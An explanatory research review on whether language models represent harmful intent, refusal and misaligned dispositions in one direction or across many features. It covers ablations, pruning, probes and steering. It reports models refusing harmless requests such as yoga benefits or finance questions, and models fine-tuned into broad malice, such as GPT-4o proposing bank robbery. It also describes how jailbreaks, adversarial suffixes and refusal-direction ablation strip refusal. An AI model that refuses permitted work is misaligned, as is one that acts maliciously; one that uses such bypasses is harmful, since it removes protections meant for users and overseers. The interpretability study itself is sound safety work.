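# Is Harmful Intent Stored in One Place or Spread Across Features in Language Models?

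## What "harmful intent in a model" means, and how features are removed

In research on language models, a request has harmful intent if its author wants to do harm or help someone else do it. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, which a model can do only if its internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal numbers represent, disagree about where that difference lies. Some experiments suggest that it lies in a single direction or a few parts of the network, and others that it is spread across many parts, none of which matters much by itself. The location matters in practice because a model's internal representation of harm can be used to filter unsafe requests, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and such a filter has to measure the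 right activity.

Researchers disagree partly about the networks themselves and partly because they remove different things, by different methods, and call all of them harm.

### One request inside a transformer

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to synthesize methamphetamine, and the reply begins "I cannot". The model is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

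x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total is called the residual stream. The Bau Lab's course notes trace the idea to a post by the AI company Anthropic. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so anything an early layer passes to a later one goes through the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found layers writing features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. If an early layer detects that the request is about making illegal drugs, that information has to travel through the stream to affect the word "cannot".

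An activation is the vector at one token and one layer, a point in a space with thousands of axes. A direction is a vector r of length one in that space, and the dot product x·r measures how far an activation x extends along it. Much of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions. If r is the direction for harm, x·r should be large for the drug request and small for the soup request. A common way to find a candidate direction is to average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference reflects whatever separates the two sets, which may include subject matter and wording as well as the concept the researchers wanted to isolate.

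A neuron is one unit inside an MLP. Many neurons respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In random samples from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found neurons much harder to interpret than the features of a sparse autoencoder, described next. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so a description of the model's computation need not be longer in neurons than in features.

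A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + e

Each dᵢ is a fixed output vector and each fᵢ is a strength, zero or positive, that depends on the activation. A feature is one pair of dᵢ and fᵢ. The constant b is the same for every activation, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the sum misses. A penalty in training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error.

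For the methamphetamine request, one of their examples, the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot". A general harm feature, which also responds to text about credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, ranked highest. This is suggestive, but it is only one prompt, and the ranking came from a linear estimate rather than from removing the feature. On two other prompts, where the researchers did both, the estimates correlated at about 0.8 with the effects of removal.

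The last tool is the linear probe, a classifier that computes w·x for an activation x and a learned vector w, then compares the result with a threshold. Researchers train it on activations labeled as coming from harmful or harmless requests.

### Four things that go by the same name

Strictly speaking, harmful intent belongs to the request. The model receives only the text, not what its writer wants, so experimenters use requests that people have labelled harmful and treat the label as a stand-in for the intent. They then look for activity inside the model that varies with the label.

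Whether a model refuses a request is separate from whether its activations mark the request as harmful. A jailbreak, a prompt built to get around refusal, can lead a model to answer a request that its activations still mark as harmful, and models also refuse harmless requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. To tell the two apart, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. Pushing the activations of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the paper's online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be shallow and may work by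 triggering words of refusal.

Harmful intent can also mean the capacity to write harmful text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied this capacity through the model's weights, the numbers set by training. They identified weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, set them to zero, and tested what else had changed. They bypassed refusal for every measurement except the refusal rate, because other abilities are hard to measure in a model that refuses every question.

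| | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations of why a request is harmful (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

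The models almost lost the ability to produce harmful text but could still recognise harm and explain it. Orgad and colleagues describe both remaining abilities as largely preserved. That seems fair for explanation but a little generous for recognition, because the altered Llama model classified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers removed weights that support refusal, the models could still write harmful answers, as one would expect if the two abilities are separate. But this removal also damaged recognition, and Qwen missed many harmful requests that it had caught before. The sets of weights behind the different abilities hardly overlapped, with any two sharing less than 3.3% of the weights in either set.

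A model's own misaligned disposition is a separate matter. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI models that become broadly malicious after training on bad advice in a narrow area, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One version of GPT-4o, trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, proposed robbing a bank when a user innocently asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers found an SAE feature for a "toxic persona". Adding its vector to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models suppressed them. They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of behaviour in a few narrow areas, but showed no general malice. A model that will not refuse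 is therefore not necessarily malicious. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights for harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, though removing a different small set did.

Because of these dissociations, a result about one process may not apply to another. An experiment that locates refusal in one place does not show that the model recognizes harm there, and a feature that makes a model toxic need not be active when an ordinary model reads a toxic request. Templeton and colleagues similarly warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying differ, so a feature that represents knowledge of lies does not prove that the model lies.

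### Removing a direction and removing a feature

Ablation means taking out some part of the model's activity and letting the rest of the computation run on, to see what changes. To ablate a direction r, subtract the stretch of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and suppose r tracks harm. If the drug request produces the activation x = (5, 5), then x·r = 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6) leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because x′·r = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the soup recipe produces (2, 1), its component along r is 2, and subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along r, so the projection makes them identical for all later layers. In a real model, the requests would also differ in many other ways, and those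 differences would remain. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this operation throughout the network, which stops later layers from writing the direction back into the stream.

Ablating SAE features starts from the sum instead. For a chosen set S of features,

x′ = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the features i in S.

This amounts to setting the chosen strengths to zero, rebuilding the activation from the remaining features, and adding the error e back unchanged. The error is not small. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a normalized squared error of 0.21, about a fifth of the signal. If an experimenter also dropped this error, they could not tell whether losing it or losing the chosen features had changed the model's behaviour.

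The two kinds of ablation can differ even when the feature and the direction point the same way. Suppose x = (5, 5) again, without the constant b, and an SAE describes x with two features. The first has vector (0.6, 0.8), identical to r, and strength 4. The second has vector (0, 1) and strength 1. They add up to (2.4, 4.2), so the error is (2.6, 0.8). Zeroing the first feature leaves (2.6, 1.8), which still has a component of 3 along r, 0.8 from the second feature and 2.2 from the error. Projection would leave a component of 0, because it removes everything along r and not just the first feature's share.

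Experimenters also choose what value to put in place of the removed part. Zero is the simplest, but the rest of the network may rarely receive it in normal use. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses mean ablation as its standard of comparison, replacing an activation with its average over the task's prompts. When applied to a single feature, mean ablation changes the activation even at tokens where the feature was inactive, while zeroing leaves those tokens unchanged.

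### Steering and probing

Steering adds a multiple of a direction, x′ = x + αr, where the experimenter chooses α. With α = −10, the drug request moves from (5, 5) to (−1, −3), which is −3 along r. The soup recipe, which had little to remove, ends up at −8. Ablation stops at zero in both cases, while steering goes past it into states that ordinary text may never produce, and the result then depends on the strength chosen. Templeton and colleagues typically had to set features outside their normal range to get interesting effects, and at around a hundred times the normal maximum the model produced nonsense. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength for each feature, keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Steering therefore shows what a direction can do to a model, while ablation is closer to showing what it was already doing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*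 (2026), a study of an image model, prefers ablation because it "has no strength to tune".

A probe reads an activation without changing it. If a probe separates harmful from harmless requests well, the activation contains that information, but later layers may not use it. Tiwari and colleagues measured this gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses, with a truth probe on Gemma when it was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by the weight the probe gave them, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features ranked highly only by probe weight and 1% for random features. Ablating the probe-only features nonetheless changed the probe's output the most. The experiment tested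 truth rather than harm, but the same reasoning applies to harm.

Probes can also miss features that matter. A probe usually reads one token, often the last, while an SAE feature may fire at only a few tokens in the middle. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in which zeroing a feature had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the final token, where the probe read. This mismatch was common on GPT-2 and two Gemma models and rare on Llama-3.1-8B.

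### Localized or distributed, and at which level

A concept is localized if one part or a few parts of the model hold it, so that removing them removes the concept or its effect on behaviour. It is distributed if many parts hold it and the model needs none of them in particular. An ablation that changes nothing does not show which is true, because other parts may carry the same information. A "part" can be a feature, a direction, a layer, a token position or a weight, and whether a concept counts as localized can depend on which of these is meant.

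Orgad and colleagues provide the clearest case of a capacity that is concentrated by one measure and scattered by another. The capacity to write harmful text looks extremely localized when measured by number of weights, since removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of them was enough to cripple it. In a model with eight billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000. The researchers then tested whether those weights sit close together by removing only the ones within a run of consecutive layers. For refusal, a run of five to seven layers reproduced the effect of intervening on the whole model, but no short run did so for harmful writing. In Llama it took half the layers, and in two Qwen models even half was not enough. Templeton and colleagues had expected something similar, because training puts little pressure on which layer implements a feature and may leave it "smeared" across several.

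Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a little later because chat software adds formatting tokens after the user's words. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Someone who looked only at the later position could conclude that harm and refusal were the same thing.

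The number of directions and the number of features can differ for a simpler reason. In the worked example, r = (0.6, 0.8) is one direction, but if the two axes are neurons, it combines both of them, so "one direction" and "two neurons" are both correct. In a real model, one direction can combine a great many neurons or SAE features, so the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction mediates refusal is compatible with a long list of features behind it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses directions to show how refusal can be controlled, and features to show which components different kinds of refusal share. The length of the feature list depends partly on the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, which became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest, a phenomenon known as feature splitting.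 Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs used many features, most with no clear meaning, to represent distinctions that have only two values.

Even at a single level, "localized" and "distributed" are two ends of a scale. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning in four models, including fine-tuning that made them misaligned. Between 7% and 27% of the features changed their activation, which is a large number of features in a large dictionary, but a small fraction of the features accounted for most of the total change. Whether this result counts as distributed or localized therefore depends on whether one counts the features that changed or adds up the size of their changes.

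## The case that one direction or a few parts hold it

The case for a localized representation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Before anyone isolated a direction for refusal, other researchers had reported directions for truth, sentiment, humour and the language of a text, and some had changed what models wrote by adding such directions to the residual stream. Harm could plausibly be represented the same way. Several later computations, such as choosing the reply's first word and deciding whether to add a warning, depend on whether a request is harmful. They all read from the same stream, so one shared direction could serve all of them. But the hypothesis also allows a network to keep a separate signal for each kind of harm, so experiments are needed to decide between the two.

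If the localized view is right, ablating the direction or the few parts that hold harmful intent should bring its effect close to zero for every kind of harmful request, because nothing else carries it. Ablating other parts of the same size should do almost nothing. Unrelated abilities should survive, since otherwise the experimenter may simply have broken the model. If the representation is distributed, the effect should fade gradually as the experimenter removes more parts.

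The main evidence comes from work on refusal, the capacity to write harmful text, and misaligned dispositions. It bears much less directly on whether a model recognizes a harmful request, which is probably what most people mean by "harmful intent" in a model.

### Refusal along one direction

The case starts with a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests at many layers and token positions. From these candidate directions, they chose the one with the clearest effect on refusal and the least effect on other behaviour. Because they selected for an effect on refusal, the result concerns refusal, and recognition of harm may be located elsewhere in the model.

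They then tested how the direction affects refusal. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the direction was ablated, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This excuse suggests that the direction might represent danger as well as refusal. Or the model may simply fill in a reason once it has begun to refuse. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues favours the second explanation, because pushing along the refusal direction generally left the model's verdict on harm unchanged. Arditi and colleagues leave the question open, and note that their direction could stand for "harm" or "danger" or for nothing that has a simple name.

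The models mostly kept their other abilities. On tests of general knowledge, science and school arithmetic, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. All five of these models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some drop is unsurprising because the test's questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

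One result fits the single-direction account less well. Chat models often run with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, and the Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. On a second benchmark of harmful requests, the three Llama-2 models without the refusal direction gave harmful answers 4% to 23% of the time with their system prompt and 61% to 80% of the time without it. The Qwen models gave harmful answers 75% to 84% of the time either way. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the wording of the prompt alone probably does not explain the difference. Something in the Llama-2 models could still hold back harmful answers after the direction was removed, which a strictly localized account would not predict.

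Arditi and colleagues also found evidence by changing the prompt without editing the model's activations. Some apparently meaningless strings of text, called adversarial suffixes, stop a model from refusing when they follow a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The researchers also ranked the model's attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention layer, by how much each wrote along the direction. With the suffix present, the top eight wrote much less and attended to the suffix instead of the instruction. So the direction tracked refusal here too, and a few heads supplied much of the activity along it. However, the experiment covered only one suffix on one small model.

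Work on weights points to a similar place. Orgad and colleagues located refusal in a short run of layers, 11 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B (counting from zero). The corresponding runs in two Qwen models are also in the middle or upper half of the network.

These results are good evidence that in many chat models one direction is enough to control refusal under ordinary conditions. Arditi and colleagues call their paper "more of an existence proof", which seems right. It shows that one such direction exists but doesn't rule out others, and later work reports several. Whether removing the direction also removes the model's knowledge of harm is a separate question.

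### Harmful writing and a very small share of the weights

To find the weights behind harmful writing, Orgad and colleagues gave each weight W a score:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss on a harmful response, which is high when the model gives that response a low probability, and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so zeroing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful response less likely. The researchers averaged each weight's score over 412 harmful requests with responses and selected the weights with the most negative averages.

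They also ranked weights by their importance for ordinary instructions and took any that ranked high off the removal list. This step builds part of the result into the method, since the removed weights cannot be the ones that matter most for ordinary tasks. But it does not guarantee that removing the weights still on the list will affect harmful writing. It would have had no effect if the two abilities relied on the same weights.

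Removing at most one weight in 100,000 substantially reduced harmful writing, but the size of the reduction depended on how Orgad and colleagues got around refusal. In their hardest main test, they disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B then fell from 0.67 to 0.35, while the pruned Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.13 and 0.46. When the researchers translated requests into other languages and added an instruction to play an unrestricted character, pruning cut harmfulness by more than 99% in all three models. Pruning worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt contained many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With 256 examples, the model's harmfulness score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24, and with 16 examples the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original.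 Further training on harmful examples restored part of the capacity for harmful writing. The researchers take this to mean that pruning damaged the route from knowledge to output but left the knowledge in place.

#### From one kind of harm to another

A small set of weights could still contain separate mechanisms for different harms, such as malware and hate speech. To test this, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights chosen using only one category of harm and measured the effect on a different one. They removed examples that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data, and checked the rest by hand. Pruning for any single category substantially reduced harmful output in all the others. Weights chosen for malware, for example, also mattered for hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The weights chosen for different categories of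 harm overlapped consistently with each other, but hardly at all with weights chosen for answering trivia questions.

This is probably the best evidence for a shared mechanism, because malware and hate speech have so little vocabulary or subject matter in common. It is less clear that harm is what they share, because developers also train models to refuse both. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning also affected answers to harmless questions about personal finance, an area where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The pruned Llama model refused 70% of these questions, up from 2% before pruning. The pruned Qwen models mostly answered them, but often apologized first. The researchers conclude that the mechanism is closely tied to whatever the model has learned to refuse.

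#### Is harmful writing special?

Pruning does not find a small, separable set of weights for every ability. To check this, Orgad and colleagues pruned factual knowledge in the same way, using 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, the capacity for harmful writing declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so they could not remove factual knowledge cleanly.

The strength of this evidence depends on which ability is used for comparison. Factual knowledge is very broad, and a useful answer to a harmful request usually contains facts, so one would expect damage to factual knowledge to impair those answers too. A narrow, harmless skill, such as writing recipes, would be a closer comparison. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities may also be separable.

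Two further controls tested whether the choice of weights mattered. Removing random weights, matched to the originals in number, location and size, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. The second control kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next group in the ranking, which is about as large. This also reduced harmfulness, which it should barely have done if the top group held the whole mechanism. The reduction was smaller than from removing the top group, by a modest amount in Llama and a larger one in the Qwen models. The selected weights are thus the most important ones but not the only ones involved, and the cut-off between them and the rest is partly a matter of choice.

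#### Localization as a product of training

The capacity for harmful writing becomes this concentrated during training. Orgad and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model released at several stages of training. They bypassed refusal and allowed pruning to lower trivia accuracy by up to ten percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 38.5%. After the next stage, direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reduction was 94.1%. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, the reduction was 39.7%, close to that of the earlier OLMo stage. Model size also mattered. In the smallest Qwen model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers could not separate harmful writing from general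 ability. The separation was clearest in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Whether this capacity is localized seems to depend on the model and its stage of training. The OLMo comparison does not isolate the cause, because the stages differ in more than the optimization method. But if the pattern is general, we may learn little about a large commercial model from findings in a small model or one without safety training.

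#### What pruning shows about recognition

In the same study, Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the recognition of harm. In Qwen2.5-14B, they found weights whose removal made the model answer "no" whenever they asked it whether a request was harmful. The pruned model still refused 81% of harmful requests and could explain well why they were harmful, scoring 4.5 out of 5, so it seems more likely to have lost the step from recognition to a yes-or-no answer than a localized detector of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no such set of weights. As they pruned more, the model's detection of harm, its factual accuracy and the coherence of its writing got worse together.

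### Emergent misalignment and a few persona features

The remaining evidence, from emergent misalignment, concerns a model's own disposition. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI explain emergent misalignment with personas the model has learned. Its original training text teaches it to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and cynics. Features for such speakers make bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them. Those features also make other bad behavior more probable, so a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars starts to behave badly in other ways.

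Wang and colleagues looked for these features by comparing SAE activations in GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose average activation rose most, steered the model with each, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

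That is impressive for one feature out of two million, but the other nine also matter and have somewhat different effects. Most of them relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. The misaligned models also differed in their mixtures of bad behaviour, and none of those mixtures matched the effect of any single feature. Wang and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that a few features control the disposition, but count against reducing it to one.

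#### OpenAI's follow-up work

Ranking features by how much their activation changed has an obvious weakness, which is that a feature may change a lot without causing anything. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by an estimate of their causal effect. For a feature with vector d, they used

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

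where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on a given answer. The formula estimates how much less likely the answer would become if one replaced the activation's component along d with its average value. It is the same kind of shortcut as the weight score, and saves running the model separately for each of about two million features. The researchers computed it for misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts, and took the difference.

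They tried this on a model with emergent misalignment and on another that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political writing, and the researchers named it "provocative". Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. This is striking support for the localized view, because the two faults do not look much alike. But many of the other features in the top hundred could also steer the models towards or away from each fault. The top feature also differed from the toxic persona feature that ranked first in the earlier study, though the two studies did not use identical models or methods.

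A second post from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features that harmful fine-tuning had weakened. The feature that fell most is active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and responds to plain explanatory writing. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. However, many of the features that best reduced misalignment when strengthened had only a limited ability to cause it when suppressed in the original model. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. If raising one feature can realign a model and lowering a different one can too, neither can be the only place where the misalignment is stored.

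#### Replication in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeated the steering experiments on four open models. The researchers chose about 30 candidate features for each model, mostly by reading descriptions of what the features respond to. They counted a feature as successful only if the steered model stayed coherent.

| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from one feature |
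|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

In both Gemma models, steering with a single feature produced more misalignment than harmful fine-tuning, which reached 35.0% in Gemma 3 and 27.5% in Gemma 2. The successful features all came from the middle layers. Steering with random features from the same pool almost never worked, so the effect depends on which feature is steered. About four in five of the hand-picked candidates also failed, and how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered.

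Features can also reverse the effect. Subtracting one for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1%. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* also reports that the features best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across the different kinds of bad advice. This result fits poorly with a simple version of the localized view, in which the part that produces the disposition should also sustain it.

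#### Weights behind the disposition

Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment through weights. They identified weights that supported bad answers in a narrow area, such as medical advice, and removed them from the original model before fine-tuning it on bad advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice, but it became much less malicious in general. Removing weights chosen from one area often protected the model when it was fine-tuned on another, but removing random weights did not help.

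The first version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* took this as a sign that one compressed mechanism for harmful output explains emergent misalignment. But removing the weights for harmful answers protected against it only occasionally, which weakened that explanation. The revised paper treats harmful output and emergent misalignment as distinct. Each may depend on a small number of weights, but apparently not the same ones.

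#### Ablating the persona features

Most of the evidence for persona features comes from steering, but if the localized view is right, removing the features should also make a misaligned model recover. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), by Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen, tests this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and selected ten features in each that seemed relevant to misalignment. The features came from a single layer in each model, the 11th in Llama and the 15th in Qwen, because steering had its largest effects around those layers.

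Arditi and Chen then set all ten features to zero and asked each model eight open-ended questions, sampling 64 answers per question. Misalignment fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, as one would expect if a few features carry much of the disposition. But some misalignment remained, and they accept that their ten features "do not capture the full story". The remaining misalignment could come from other features in the same layer, from other layers, or from the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

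## The case that it is spread over many features

Refusal, harmful writing and misaligned dispositions all concern what a model does, rather than how it registers that a request is harmful. The best-known evidence that it registers this across many features comes from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried in 2025 to detect harmful intent in prompts from SAE features. Single features did poorly, and small sets of features did worse than a plain linear probe on new kinds of prompt. The researchers had expected one feature, or a handful, to work well, including on new kinds of prompt.

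### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2

The researchers labelled a prompt harmful if the user asked for something harmful, even when a jailbreak got the model to comply, so the experiment is about harmful intent rather than refusal. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, usually taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Using only the values at the token that closes the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about harm there.

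The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with everyday instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. A probe could tell these apart by vocabulary alone, so the training data also included harder cases. Some were harmful requests with jailbreaks attached, and others were harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test, which used prompts of a different kind from the training data, drew on other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks (repeating the text in capitals and finding synonyms for its key words). There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

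The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt (out of distribution). The best single SAE feature was clearly worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes using five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, though the researchers estimated that fitting the training set took about 20. Probes using these small sets of features lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected them to do better.

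A near-perfect linear probe may look like a win for the localized view, because it reads a single direction w. But substituting the SAE's description of an activation gives

w·x = w·b + Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e

so the score is a sum of contributions from every active feature, plus a constant and a contribution from the reconstruction error. One feature contributing 3 and thirty features contributing 0.1 each produce the same score. The linear probe shows that one direction is enough to read harmful intent from outside. The sparse probes suggest that this direction does not match any one feature, or any small set, in these SAEs.

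This is compatible with the general harm feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature can respond to many kinds of harmful text and still detect harmful intent poorly, for instance if it also responds when a user asks for a word count of that text.

### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the gap and suspect that several are true at once. Only one of them is that the model itself spreads harmful intent over many features.

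Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts. In that case even a perfect SAE, with one feature for each concept the model uses, would need many features to identify it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had 40 features for different signs of harm and that each harmful request activated four of them at random. A probe reading five of the features would miss 57% of harmful requests, a probe reading 20 would miss 5%, and a direction that gave weight to all 40 would miss none. Small sets did much better than this on familiar prompts, perhaps because those prompts showed a narrower range of signs. If harmful intent does involve many concepts, better SAEs should not make a small set sufficient, and performance on new prompts should keep rising as the probe gets more features. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that harmful intent is a vague category that depends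 on the labelers' values, though they point out that the linear probe's success on new datasets would then be surprising.

Alternatively, the model may have the right concepts and the SAE may have learned them badly. Better training should then improve the best single feature. The original SAEs were trained on general text, without conversations written by the model, and further training on chats closed about half the gap between the best single feature and the linear probe. But the researchers tried several versions of this training, including one that added the probe's own prompts, and found no clear difference between them. If poor training explains the whole gap, closing the rest would take a method they did not try.

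Another possibility is that the SAE's dictionary lacks some of the directions that make up harmful intent. A probe would then do worse on the SAE's reconstruction of an activation than on the activation itself. Smith and colleagues found that with the original SAE, performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With an SAE trained further on chats, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. These probes could use every feature, so the drop must come from what the SAE leaves out. This seems the best supported of the four explanations, and it accounts for at least part of the result. The fact that a few features are not enough is therefore weaker evidence that the model spreads harmful intent over many.

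Finally, a sparse probe may use features for accidental properties of the data instead of features for harm. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating HarmBench from Alpaca appeared to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. If such features were still the main problem, deleting them from a sparse probe should restore its performance on new data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried this for three concepts unrelated to harm, using a language model to pick out irrelevant features. In two cases, pruning raised performance on new data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the drop from familiar to new data. In the third, the researchers concluded that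 the probe needed all eight of its features.

### What a probe leaves open

Smith and colleagues measured how many SAE features an outside classifier needs to recognize harmful intent. They did not ablate anything in this experiment, so they did not test how many features the model itself uses, which may be more or fewer. For example, Gemma could rely on one feature that makes a mediocre classifier, or it could leave unused most of the information that the linear probe picks up.

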